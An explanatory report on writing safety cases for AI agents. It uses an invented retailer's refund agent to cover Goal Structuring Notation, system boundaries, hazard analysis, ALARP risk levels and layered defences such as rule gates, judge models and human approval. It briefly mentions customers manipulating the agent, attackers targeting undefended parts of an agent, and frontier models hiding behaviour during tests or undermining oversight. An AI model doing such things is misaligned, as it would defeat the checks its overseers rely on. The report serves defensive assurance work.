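# Safety cases for AI agents protected by layered defences

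## Safety cases, Goal Structuring Notation and a worked example of an agent

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, oil platforms, railways and aircraft for decades, and an organisation that wants to use an AI agent can write one too. An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as databases, email or a code shell. The developer is the company that trained the model, and the deployer is the organisation that uses the agent in a particular setting. They are often different companies, and the deployer then knows much less about the model than the developer does.

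An agent differs from a chatbot in having tools. A chatbot's mistake usually causes harm only if somebody reads it and acts on it, whereas an agent acts by itself. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on keeping agents safe while they run, describes this as a closed loop in which the model's plan changes something in the world, and the model observes the result and plans again from there. An early mistake can therefore lead to later ones. The model's reasoning is also non-deterministic, so the same request may lead to different actions on different days.

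Deployers respond by putting several defences around the agent. This report calls each one a layer, meaning a defence that can, by itself, stop some path from the agent to a harm. The reason to have more than one is that nobody can list in advance all the ways an agent might fail. The position paper goes further and holds that any design with a single layer of enforcement is inadequate, however well its engineers build it. A deployer need not accept all of this strong claim to justify using several layers, because any one defence is likely to miss something and a different sort of defence may catch part of what it missed.

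### A retailer's refund agent

All the sections use the same invented example, an online retailer with an agent that answers customers' messages. The agent has tools for reading order records, emailing customers and issuing refunds. Say a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. Without involving any staff, the agent looks up the order, finds that the kettle cost £45 and arrived last week, issues the refund and emails the customer to confirm it.

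Hazard 1 is a refund that is not owed. The customer might be lying about the kettle, or the agent might misread the order or pay the same claim twice. Hazard 2 is one customer's records reaching someone else. The agent could paste the wrong order history into an email, or a stranger could persuade it to reveal a customer's address. Hazard 2 is harder to reverse, because the retailer can write off £45 and may recover it, but cannot take back an email that someone has read.

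The retailer has five layers:

1. The model's own safety training. The developer trained the model to refuse to help with fraud and to keep personal data private. The retailer did not build this layer; it came with the model.
2. Permissions. The agent can read only the current customer's records, and it cannot issue a refund above a fixed maximum.
3. A rule layer, which checks every tool call against fixed, hand-written rules and uses no language model. One rule might block a second refund on the same order.
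4. A judge, which is a language model that reads the action the agent proposes and gives a verdict on it.
5. Human approval. A member of staff has to approve any refund above £200.

The rule layer and the judge are both gates. A gate inspects a proposed action before the agent carries it out, and allows it, blocks it or passes it to a person.

The head of customer service could not prove to the board that the agent is safe by showing it this list, because not all five layers protect against every hazard. If the agent pays a £60 refund that the retailer does not owe, no member of staff will see it, because it is below £200. The limit on which records the agent can read does not prevent the refund, and £60 is within the maximum the agent can pay. Only the training, the rules and the judge remain. The count changes again for hazard 2, because staff approve refunds and never see the emails. The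 list also gives no reason to think that the layers that do apply are good enough. To argue that the agent is safe, the retailer would have to state which layers stand between the agent and each hazard, why those layers suffice, and what evidence supports each of those statements.

### What a safety case is and where it came from

Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, defined a safety case by its purpose, which is to make a "clear, comprehensive and defensible argument" that a system is "acceptably safe" to use in a particular context. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, still used almost the same words.

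Kelly explained each term in the definition, and "acceptably" and "context" matter a great deal for agents. Absolute safety is out of reach, so "acceptably" means the writer has to convince someone that the system is safe enough, measured against some notion of tolerable risk. "Context" matters because almost anything is unsafe if people use it in the wrong way, and Kelly invites the reader to try arguing for the safety of a house brick. "System" is deliberately broad and can mean a network of pipes or a set of operating procedures. On that reading, the retailer's system includes the model, the tools, the gates and the staff who approve large refunds.

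Neither of the retailer's hazards would injure anyone, so a strict engineer might prefer the wider term "assurance case", which covers security and other properties as well as safety. The argument has the same form under either name, so "safety case" is adequate here.

Safety cases developed in British industry, mostly after disasters. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases*, trace them to the nuclear industry of the 1950s, and Hawkins names the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 as one of the accidents that led to them. The Nuclear Installations Act of 1965 then required every nuclear plant to obtain a licence before it could operate. One standard licence condition requires the operator to produce and maintain an adequate safety case (Wilkinson, 2002, *Safety Cases*).

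The chemical industry came next. In 1974 several tonnes of cyclohexane escaped from a plant at Flixborough after a botched modification, and the explosion killed 28 people. The government's expert committee proposed identifying major hazards, controlling them and limiting the damage if control failed. A release at Seveso in Italy in 1976 led to a European directive with a similar approach, and from 1984 British manufacturers had to write a safety report describing their dangerous substances, the possible major accidents and their measures against them.

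The offshore oil industry was late to adopt safety cases. In 1988 the Piper Alpha platform caught fire in the North Sea and 167 men died. Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations. The first, quoted in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation. Regulations requiring this followed in 1992. In Kelly's view, the companies involved in Piper Alpha and in the Clapham rail crash the same year had failed to show that they had thought about safety systematically and thoroughly, although they had standards and were not simply ignorant of safety.

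Under these regimes the operator writes the case and an independent regulator challenges it. Wilkinson, an offshore safety official, thought most of the benefit came from writing the case. While preparing its case, the operator of one platform from the 1970s found long stretches of pressure-relief pipework with no emergency shutdown valves, and spent some £6 million fixing this. If a retailer has no regulator, someone else, perhaps an auditor or a risk committee, has to challenge its case.

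Safety cases have since spread to railways, cars, medical devices, defence and high-rise buildings. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes recent proposals to use them for the most capable AI models. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles. Manufacturers must show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that the major car markets, including China, the European Union, Japan and the United States, support the rules. The draft required a structured safety case with claims, arguments and supporting evidence, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

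For a deployer, though, the closest precedent is probably in English hospitals. Since 2009 the National Health Service has had one safety standard for companies that make health IT systems, now called DCB0129, and another for organisations that use them, DCB0160. According to Shahidipour (2026), in *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971*, the manufacturer must give the hospital its clinical safety case report, including any precautions it leaves to the hospital. The hospital then assesses the risks that arise locally from its workflow, its staff training and the other systems it connects to. A retailer's relationship to the developer of its model is much like the hospital's to the manufacturer. The precedent is imperfect because the standards predate AI agents. In NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, all the focus groups identified gaps in what the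 standards cover, including AI governance.

### How it differs from a checklist, a risk register and test results

Most organisations already have documents that look a bit like a safety case.

A checklist records that somebody did certain things. Wilkinson gives the example of a British rule from 1965: after anyone set the tools on a power press, nobody could use it until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device. A factory could follow that rule exactly without knowing why it worked. The Factories Act of 1961 instead told factories to fence off every dangerous part of their machinery securely, and let them decide which parts were dangerous and how to fence them. Safety cases belong to this goal-setting tradition. Kelly points out that even a prescriptive rule depends on an argument that meeting the requirement implies some degree of safety, but whoever wrote the rule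 made that argument. Inspectors had watched factories for more than a century before they wrote the power press rule. Nobody has comparable experience with refund agents, so a retailer that ticks off "judge installed" is relying on an argument that perhaps no one has made.

A risk register, which safety engineers call a hazard log, lists what could go wrong and what the organisation is doing about it. A safety case depends on this log, and normally cites and summarises it. Feakins and colleagues insist that risk assessment must underpin the whole case. But an entry such as "unowed refunds: judge in place" records a decision without giving any reason to believe that a judge is enough. DCB0129 therefore requires both a hazard log and a clinical safety case report.

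A safety case also needs plenty of evidence, such as test results. Kelly, who had reviewed a number of safety cases, often found hundreds of pages of technical analysis with little explanation of how it related to the safety objectives, so readers had to guess at the argument. Kelly's rule is that argument without evidence is unfounded and evidence without argument is unexplained. Suppose the retailer has a report on how its judge handled a batch of made-up refund requests. Before the report is useful in the safety case, someone has to state which claim it supports and explain why the made-up requests resemble those that real customers and fraudsters will send.

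### Goal Structuring Notation

A safety argument can be written in ordinary prose. Kelly gives a short example of an argument that a system meets a "defence in depth" principle in two ways: several physical barriers stand between the hazard and the environment, and a protection system guards those barriers and limits the damage if one fails. Each point includes a reference to the section that gives the details. This works well for two items, but a long document needs many more cross-references, and readers can end up understanding the argument differently.

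Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way of drawing the argument as a diagram. Researchers at the University of York devised it in the early 1990s, and early users applied it to the Eurofighter's avionics, Rolls-Royce engine controls and the extension of London's Jubilee Line. A working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) maintains the reference text, the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). The table gives examples of GSN's six core elements from the part of the retailer's argument about hazard 2.

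| Element | Drawn as | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | The order lookup returns only the current customer's records. |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How a claim breaks down into smaller claims | Argument over each tool that handles customer records |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to a piece of evidence | Access test report for the order lookup |
| Context | Round-ended box | Information that fixes what a claim or strategy covers | List of the agent's tools |
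| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | A statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported | The retailer's login identifies the customer correctly. |
| Justification | Oval marked "J" | A reason for making the claim or taking the approach | The agent can reach records only through its tools, so a split by tool leaves no gap. |

A goal must be a full sentence that makes a single claim, so that a reader can ask whether it is true. SCSC's first sample goal is "System X can tolerate single component failures". A solution must be a noun phrase, because it only points to a document. If an author writes "tests show that the lookup is secure" inside a solution's circle, that is a new claim and needs its own support.

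Two kinds of link join the elements. "Supported by", drawn as a line with a solid arrowhead, runs from a goal to a strategy, another goal or a solution, and from a strategy to a goal. It may not run from a strategy to a solution, so every piece of evidence directly supports a stated claim. "In context of", drawn as a line with a hollow arrowhead, runs from a goal or strategy to a context, an assumption or a justification. The links may not form a loop, because a claim would then help to support itself.

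Contexts and assumptions also apply to everything beneath the element they are attached to. If the retailer attaches the assumption about its login high in the diagram, every claim below relies on that assumption, even where the diagram does not repeat it. A justification applies only to the element it is attached to.

Some branches can be left unfinished. A hollow diamond at the bottom of a goal or strategy marks it as undeveloped, meaning that the author has not yet argued for it. This is useful in a draft because readers can see at once where the argument stops.

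When a goal has two goals beneath it, the diagram's author is asserting that if both of those are true, the goal above is true as well. The reader may reject that assertion. SCSC says explicitly that putting an argument into GSN does nothing to establish its truth. The notation makes the argument definite enough to dispute. One of SCSC's samples has a primary and a secondary protection system, built to different levels of rigour, and SCSC remarks that a reader could reasonably ask whether anyone had shown that those levels suit the hazards.

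Much of this goes back to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who in the 1950s studied how people argue when they cannot prove their point. He distinguished between a claim, the data offered for it, and the warrant, which is the reason the data bear on the claim. A GSN strategy has roughly the same role as a warrant. Toulmin also included rebuttals, the circumstances in which a claim might fail, and safety engineers now record such doubts as "defeaters". Hawkins stresses that safety arguments are mostly inductive in Toulmin's sense, so the evidence can make the top claim probable but not certain.

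The main alternative to GSN is Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), which the British consultancy Adelard developed in the 1990s and which also draws on Toulmin. Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, name the two as the most widely used structured graphical notations for assurance cases. CAE has three building blocks: claims, arguments that explain why evidence or lower-level claims support a claim, and the evidence itself. A reader who can follow one notation will have little trouble with the other.

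### The top of the retailer's argument

Kelly's method for building a GSN diagram has six steps: state the claim, define its terms, choose a strategy, set out what the strategy relies on, write the smaller claims that the strategy calls for, and repeat until each claim is small enough to rest directly on evidence. Hawkins applies it to an insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use", and context elements specify the pump, what counts as routine use and what "adequately safe" means. The strategy is to deal with each hazard in the hazard log. The log lists three hazards (blood sugar too low, blood sugar too high, and infection), so the strategy calls for three smaller claims, or goals.

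The retailer can start in the same way. Here is the top of its diagram, written as indented text:

- G1 (goal): The refund agent is acceptably safe to handle customers' messages.
  - *in context of* C1 (context): The retailer's description of the agent, its tools and its tasks
  - *supported by* St1 (strategy): Argument over each identified hazard
    - *in context of* A1 (assumption): Unowed refunds and the disclosure of records are the only credible hazards.
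    - *supported by* G2 (goal, undeveloped): The risk of a refund that is not owed is acceptably low.
    - *supported by* G3 (goal, undeveloped): The risk of one customer's records reaching someone else is acceptably low.

The structure so far includes neither evidence nor the five layers. The examples in the table would go under G3, starting with the strategy of taking each tool in turn and ending, on one branch, with the access test report. The layers will appear lower down, as reasons for believing G2 and G3, and a layer that does nothing about a hazard will not appear under that hazard's goal.

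A critic could easily challenge A1. If the agent could also do harm by, say, emailing a customer dangerous advice about a faulty heater, G1 could be false even if G2 and G3 were both true. A critic could also challenge the words "acceptably safe", because C1 describes the agent but doesn't give a level of risk that the retailer would accept. Without that level, nobody could say what would show G1 to be wrong.

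## What the top-level claim has to specify

Suppose the retailer's head of customer service shortens G1 to "the agent is safe" and adds that it got through 10,000 test conversations without leaking anything. *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?*, an essay whose example is a charity's agent that reads donor records and sends emails, separates four things a speaker might mean by this: that nobody saw a leak in the tests, that the agent passed the test suite, that it will not leak in real use, or that it cannot leak. The tests show only the first two. According to the essay, people often jump from these to "cannot leak" without noticing.

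The board cares about how the agent behaves in real use, and the claim "the agent is safe" is useless for judging that because no evidence could refute it. If a customer's address leaks, the head of customer service can reply that the agent was running an old prompt at the time, that the customer wrote in Welsh, or that one leak a year is still safe. The claim allows all three replies because it doesn't specify which agent, which customers or how many leaks. The retailer can fix it by adding these details one at a time.

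### The system and its boundary

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that the American aviation regulator certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but certifies software only as part of a specific function in a specific aeroplane. It does this because hazards lie in a system's surroundings. Similarly, a language model is neither safe nor unsafe at issuing refunds until someone connects it to a payment tool.

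The first rewrite is therefore "release 1 of the refund agent is safe", with a list of what release 1 contains: the exact model version, the prompt, the three tools, the permissions, the rule set, the judge (with its own model version and prompt) and the procedure for approving refunds above £200. If the retailer changes any of these, it has a different system and must check whether the old argument still applies.

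Someone then has to decide what else belongs on the list. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, describes the usual method as imagining a large causal diagram of the world and drawing a border on it. Everything inside the border is the system, usually the parts the designer controls, and everything outside is the environment. If the border is too tight, the argument leaves out some of the risks the designer is responsible for, and if it is too wide, the designer has to answer for risks that nobody on the project can do anything about.

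The retailer's draft argument about customer records makes the first mistake by assuming that "the retailer's login identifies the customer correctly". This treats the login as part of the environment, but the login belongs to the retailer. If it accepts an order number and a postcode, anyone who finds a discarded parcel label can get in, and the safety case would not cover this. The login should be inside the boundary, with its own claim and evidence. The staff who approve large refunds should be inside it too, including how they work when 300 requests are waiting on the Monday after Christmas. Bloomfield and Rushby write that complex systems can fail because engineers consider only the equipment, or in AI only the algorithm, and forget the people and services around it.

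Including customers' own mailboxes would be the opposite mistake, because the retailer cannot stop a thief who has broken into a customer's email from reading the refund confirmation. The retailer can state the assumption that customers control their registered email addresses, and keep confirmation emails short in case some do not.

The model belongs inside the system that the top-level claim covers because the retailer chose it and could replace it, even though the retailer did not train it and cannot inspect it. The retailer has to rely on the developer's claims about what happened during training.

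### When the other party is also an agent

The retailer's courier might also have an agent, which handles claims for parcels damaged on the way. When a customer reports a cracked kettle, the refund agent would ask the courier's agent whether the driver recorded any damage, and pay if the answer is yes.

The retailer can't read the prompt of the courier's agent or stop the courier from changing it overnight, so putting that agent inside the boundary would mean making promises about a system the retailer doesn't control. Even with the agent outside, the claim has to cover failures that arise in the exchange between the two agents. For example, the courier's agent might reply "damage claim received" only to acknowledge the question, and the refund agent might treat this as confirmation of damage. The retailer would then refund everyone who asks, even though neither agent has malfunctioned.

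*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, deals with such failures, which "no single organisation's controls can reach". It sorts deployments by how much governance the agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment with agreed rules, and none of them can control the whole. In open environments, agents meet over public infrastructure with no central authority. The further a deployer moves from singular governance, the more its safety depends on controls that others operate.

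The courier's agent could come under federated governance if the two companies signed a contract that fixed the possible answers ("damage recorded", "no damage recorded", "unknown") and required notice of changes. The boundary would then be at the exchange of messages. The retailer would be responsible for whatever its own agent does with a reply, whether or not the reply is true. The courier's good conduct would still be an assumption. The contract would give it some support, but wouldn't show that the courier was keeping its promises.

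A customer's personal shopping assistant is harder to deal with because it belongs to the open environment, and the retailer may not know it is there. Reid and colleagues note that the assumption of a human on the other side is becoming less reliable. An assistant could file forty damage claims in an evening, more than most customers would have the patience to file. The report considers two settings for open environments, one of which is an agent whose deployer has locked down its operating scope. For the retailer, this could mean one refund claim per account per day, with staff handling the rest.

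So the boundary passes the test, but each outside agent weakens the claim above it, because more of the claim then depends on assumptions the retailer cannot guarantee. For release 1, the retailer leaves out the courier's agent and adds the daily limit to its rules.

### The operating context

The operating context is the set of tasks, users, tools, data and conditions for which the retailer makes its claim. Long calls the environmental part of this the "operational design domain". The safety case doesn't need to show how the system would behave in contrived situations it was never meant for.

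A deployer who describes the context from the manual can easily miss what people do. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from intensive care. The written procedure tells nurses to have a prescription before they start an infusion, but in an emergency a doctor may tell them to go ahead and write the prescription later. An AI system built around the written procedure would hold up the infusion when the patient urgently needed it. The retailer should likewise find out how its staff handle refunds in practice. If they never ask regular customers for a photograph of the damage, a rule that demands one will annoy those customers and push staff to override it.

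Safety arguments usually concentrate on harm from intended use and leave out adversarial use, according to Long. That omission would undermine this safety case, because retailers routinely receive false refund claims. Bloomfield and Rushby want safety and security considered together, and cite the slogan "if it's not secure it's not safe". The context in the retailer's safety case should therefore state that some customers are dishonest and that some will try to manipulate the agent.

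The top-level claim should also specify the volume of conversations. A leak rate of one in 100,000 conversations means about one leak every 20 months at 5,000 conversations a month, and 50 leaks a month at five million. Agents are very easy to replicate, and Bloomfield and Rushby warn that minor risks may become intolerable when replicated on a vast scale.

Finally, the context can exclude some hazards, such as dangerous advice about a faulty heater. The retailer can decide that the agent will pass product safety messages to staff instead of handling them. The second rewrite of the claim is: "Release 1 of the refund agent is safe when it handles order and refund messages in English from logged-in customers, some of them dishonest, at up to 5,000 conversations a month."

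### Finding the hazards

The word "safe" is still too vague, and the retailer needs to replace it with a list of harms. Experience in aviation suggests how important this list is. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to implement the safety requirements, and that the failures came from requirements that did not address the hazards. In the fatal Boeing 737 crashes, for instance, the requirements did not address the likelihood and hazards of a fault in a single sensor.

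*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Engineers use STPA in aviation and for autonomous vehicles to find harms that arise from interactions between parts, even when every part works properly. This suits agents, because the harm often comes from a combination of tool calls rather than from any single call.

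Their example is an office agent that resolves calendar clashes and can list events, change them and send emails. A user's appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in an email explaining the change to colleagues, even though there is no attacker and every tool works.

The analyst starts with the people the agent affects, including those affected indirectly, such as the colleagues. For each of them, the analyst writes down what they value and restates it as a loss, so that privacy becomes "private information leaks". The analyst then asks which actions by the system could cause that loss, decides which losses are important enough to address, and writes a requirement for each. One requirement for the calendar agent is that emails about a changed event must not include private reasons unless the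 user has authorised it.

A language model may or may not follow such a requirement, and nobody can verify the requirement as it stands. Doshi and colleagues therefore translate requirements into rules that a program can check, about where data flows and the order in which the agent calls its tools. In the calendar example, event details are hidden from people who are not attending, anything derived from private data is at least as private, and no email may contain data that its recipient is not allowed to see. A separate rule on order requires the agent to email every attendee once after each change to an event.

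Applying the method to the retailer's hazard 2, one customer's records reaching someone else, shows that the retailer had overlooked people who receive presents. Say a customer sends a kettle to a former partner, who has moved and gets the courier to redirect the parcel. The order record now contains the new address, and the agent is allowed to read it because the order belongs to the buyer. When the buyer asks where the parcel went, a helpful agent tells them. The former partner may have had good reasons for keeping that address private, and may never have been a customer. Hazard 2 should therefore be widened to "personal details in an order reach someone who has no right to them".

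The agent could also cause the same loss by emailing order details to an address that someone supplies during the conversation, or by carrying details over from one customer's conversation to the next. The retailer can now write rules for all three actions and sort them into the four tiers that Doshi and colleagues propose.

| Tier | Calendar agent | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist: always refuse | Private event details going into an email | Order details going to any address except the one on the account; a lookup of a second customer's order in the same conversation |
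| Mustlist: always require | One email to each attendee after a change | One confirmation to the account holder after each refund |
| Allowlist: permit without asking | The first email to each attendee after a change | A fixed-template email with the order number, item and amount |
| Confirmation: ask a person | Including private information in an email | Emailing a delivery address that the buyer did not enter |

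The confirmation tier has to work differently for the retailer. The calendar agent asks its user to confirm, because the user owns the private information. The refund agent's user may be the person who should not have the address, so a member of staff has to decide instead. This adds work for the staff, and Doshi and colleagues warn that people who get too many confirmation requests stop paying attention.

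Software outside the model has to enforce the rules by intercepting each tool call before it takes effect. It also needs labels that show which data is private. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that makes such labels optional and minimal. Doshi and colleagues propose compulsory labels for what a tool can do, how confidential its data is and how far to trust its output. The retailer owns its order database and can label the fields itself.

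A language model processes everything in its context together, so once the agent has read the redirected address, anything it writes afterwards might draw on that address. A strict rule about derived data would therefore block every later email to the buyer. The simplest fix is to mask the field so that the agent never reads it. This may create another hazard, because an agent that sees only the original address might send a replacement kettle there.

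Doshi and colleagues tested the idea on a formal model of the calendar agent. A program called the Alloy Analyzer searched all possible sequences of steps up to a limited length. Without the rules, it quickly found leaks, such as private data in an outside email. With the rules, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and tell the participants. This is good evidence that the rules are consistent and leave the agent useful. But Doshi and colleagues have yet to build the software that would enforce the rules on a running agent, and the rules would fail if a label were wrong. The rules also do little for hazard 1, because no label on the retailer's data can establish whether a kettle arrived cracked.

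### How much risk to accept

If the top-level claim lists harms but sets no acceptable level for them, the head of customer service could still make one last excuse, that one leak a year is safe.

One way to set a level is to compare the agent with what it replaces. Habli and colleagues describe a satellite system for detecting wildfires that must raise no more false alarms than the existing alert service, which averages 52 a month. If about one in 100 of the refunds paid by the retailer's staff was not owed, the retailer could require the agent to do no worse. With 1,000 refunds a month averaging £40, that would allow ten refunds that were not owed, or £400 a month. The retailer bears this loss itself and may accept it if the agent saves more.

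Hazard 2 is different because the loss falls on other people. Bloomfield and Rushby call tolerability a social and political question that depends on who bears the risks and who gets the benefits. Habli and colleagues want the argument to show that no group bears risk without any benefit. The former partner is in that position, and the harm is permanent, so the retailer sets a much stricter limit of one conversation in 100,000.

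British safety regulation has a method for cases where one party creates a risk and another bears it. The method grew out of nuclear power. In 1988 the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, published a document on the tolerability of risk from nuclear stations. According to the European ALARA Network's *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*, it aimed to move beyond the premise that things are either safe or not safe. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* recounts that the 1992 edition defined three regions of risk, which BowTiePro's *What is ALARP?* describes as parts of a triangle. Risks at the top are unacceptable whatever the benefits, and risks at the bottom are so small that people regard them as insignificant. Risks in between are tolerable only if they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

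"Reasonably practicable" has a definite meaning that dates from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. Guidance from the Ministry of Defence (2013) contrasts it with "practicable", which would require every measure that current knowledge makes possible, whatever the expense. Under the weaker standard, the organisation weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may reject a measure only when these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. It must therefore still adopt a measure whose burden only somewhat outweighs its benefit.

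Hazard 2 can serve as an example. At the limit of one in 100,000, with 60,000 conversations a year, the retailer expects 0.6 disclosures a year. If it values the harm of each at £5,000, the yearly risk is £3,000. Using fixed templates for all emails might halve this, a benefit of £1,500, and cost £2,500 a year to maintain. ALARP requires the templates because £2,500 is not grossly out of proportion to £1,500, although ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject them. Having a member of staff read every email might cost £60,000 for a similar benefit. That is about forty times the benefit, and the retailer could reasonably refuse. Under HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, the retailer would first deduct from the cost of the templates any money they saved it.

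The weak point is the £5,000 figure, which someone at the retailer chose and which is far too low for a person in hiding from a former partner. British health and safety law does not cover leaked order histories, so the retailer applies the test voluntarily. Still, the retailer has to write the calculation down, so critics can challenge the figure. The limit of one in 100,000 is the most the retailer will tolerate, and ALARP requires it to go lower where it can.

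### The finished claim

One omission remains, the period. Habli and colleagues' template claims safety throughout a system's entire operational life. That would be rash for an agent whose model the developer may withdraw within a year, so the retailer claims six months. The top of the diagram now reads:

- G1 (goal): From 1 January to 30 June 2027, release 1 of the refund agent, used within its operating context, keeps each listed harm within its accepted level.
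  - *in context of* C1 (system): The listed versions of the model, prompt, tools, permissions, rules and judge; the login; the staff approval procedure
  - *in context of* C2 (operating context): Order and refund messages in English from logged-in customers, some of them dishonest; up to 5,000 conversations and 1,000 refunds a month; no product safety advice; no link to another company's agent
  - *in context of* C3 (harms): Refunds that are not owed; personal details in an order reaching someone with no right to them
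  - *in context of* C4 (accepted levels): At most 1 refund in 100 not owed; at most 1 conversation in 100,000 with a disclosure, and fewer where reasonably practicable

G1 is a much better claim than "the agent is safe" because it is specific enough to check. For example, if 30 of January's 1,000 refunds turn out not to have been owed, the head of customer service will have a hard time defending G1.

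### Whether a very capable agent can be described this way

Long, a doctoral student among the safety assurance researchers at York, doubts that the method carries over to highly capable AI. Long argues that anyone who tries to apply it immediately runs into the unsolved scientific problems of "agent foundations", the theoretical study of what agents are and how they reason. Long sees this as a growing source of disagreement between people who worry about advanced AI and people who expect humanity to muddle through. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) makes a related complaint, finding that safety practices for the most capable models are often misaligned with established risk management.

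The boundary best illustrates the difficulty. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey from agent foundations, considers agents that are part of the environment they act on and are made of parts that can be modified and can work against each other. An agent with a code shell is already a little like this. It can write a program, start a second agent or edit a settings file, so the list in C1 may be out of date within hours. *embedded agency as a lens on llm systems*, a blog post by a newcomer to the field, argues that the line between a language model and its environment is clear only within a single session with a user. Beyond that, the model's outputs influence people, and developers may train the next model on the conversations.

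The operating context is also hard to specify. A refund agent has a short list of tasks, but a general assistant does whatever its users ask, and its actions change the conditions in which it works. Harms are hard to list in advance because an agent that finds its own means to a goal can cause kinds of damage that no analyst anticipated.

The BIG argument offers a partial answer. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. Habli and colleagues use it to mean that a safety case should start from the whole system and its social setting, and bring in arguments about the model underneath. Their system-level claim has two branches, one that the system is sufficiently safe inside its operating context and one that it is sufficiently safe outside it. The description of the context then doesn't have to be perfect, provided that the case explains what happens when the agent leaves that context.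 For example, if a customer mentions an electric shock halfway through a refund request, the agent should stop and fetch a person. The weakness is that something has to detect that the agent has left its context, and Habli and colleagues admit that it is hard to check an AI component's performance while it runs, because the right answer is usually not available for comparison.

They also deal with the assumption that the list of hazards is complete. A marker at that point in their diagram leads to a separate argument about how the analysts generated, reviewed and updated the list. The retailer could replace its unsupported assumption with an account of its STPA work. That work makes an omission less likely but cannot rule one out.

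Habli and colleagues concede that, in the most capable models, some abilities are worrying in any context, such as hiding behaviour during tests or undermining oversight, and that "we should ensure the models do not exhibit them, with high confidence". They do not say how to get that confidence, and they describe safety arguments for frontier models as at an early stage. An engineer can accept the whole BIG argument and still need the science Long is asking for.

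The other response is to narrow the agent's job. Doshi and colleagues consider only agents with one task, because nobody can write precise safety requirements for an agent that might do anything. They accept less autonomy and usefulness, and think some high-stakes settings should have no agent at all. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the same approach in older industries. Engineers keep a reactor within limits on pressure, temperature and flow, which a simple guard can check without a detailed model of the core.

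This works well for the retailer because its agent has three tools, no code shell and no way to edit its own permissions, so the boundary in C1 holds however capable the model is. Narrowing the job limits what the model can reach, not what it is capable of, and the protection lasts only as long as those limits hold. It also doesn't help a company that wants an assistant with a code shell, open internet access and broad freedom to act. Long's objection still applies to that agent, and an honest safety case would have to leave some of its goals undeveloped.

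## Arguing that the defences hold when one layer fails

Within six months, somebody may mistype a permission, an update may break a rule, or the judge may start approving everything. G1 covers the whole period, so the retailer's safety case has to cover the days when a layer is broken as well as the days when they all work. The usual target is the single-failure claim that if any one layer fails completely, the remaining layers still keep the harm below the accepted level.

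Whether the defences hold when one layer fails depends on which layers guard against which harm, so having several layers is not enough to prove the claim. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026), for example, recommends combining input filtering, tool gating, output screening, sandboxing, monitoring and human approval. It states that each layer "operates independently", so an attacker who defeats one layer will face many more, but that may not be true for every harm. The term "defence in depth" does little to clarify this, because people use it for three different arrangements.

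### Redundancy, coverage and recovery

Defences are redundant when several layers can each stop the same harm. For example, if the rule layer misses a second refund for the same kettle, the judge may still block it.

Under coverage, each layer deals with a different harm or a different route to one. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* argues for layers of this kind. One checks that an action fits the user's intent and the policy, another that the environment is in a suitable state, and another that the action is dynamically feasible. The paper argues that a system can verify these properties only at different stages of execution, so no layer can do another's job. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proves a small, related result about a defence that receives inputs from only one part of an agent's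 attack surface. If an attack enters solely through another part, the defence receives the same input as it would without the attack. It therefore adds nothing to the chance of detection, and a rational attacker will pick whichever part has no defence.

A recovery layer limits or repairs the damage after something has gone wrong. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) distinguishes fault tolerance, which corrects an error before it becomes a failure, from failure management and resilience, which deal with the failure itself. One of its examples is a failed train that stops and then leaves service. Similarly, the retailer's maximum refund limits each loss, and the retailer can ask the customer for the money back.

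Only redundancy directly supports the claim that the defences hold when one layer fails. If the layers provide only coverage, each is the sole protection against some kind of harm, so three layers create three single points of failure. Recovery helps only if the accepted level measures the harm that remains after repair. The retailer's levels count unowed refunds and disclosures, so getting £45 back does not lower the count.

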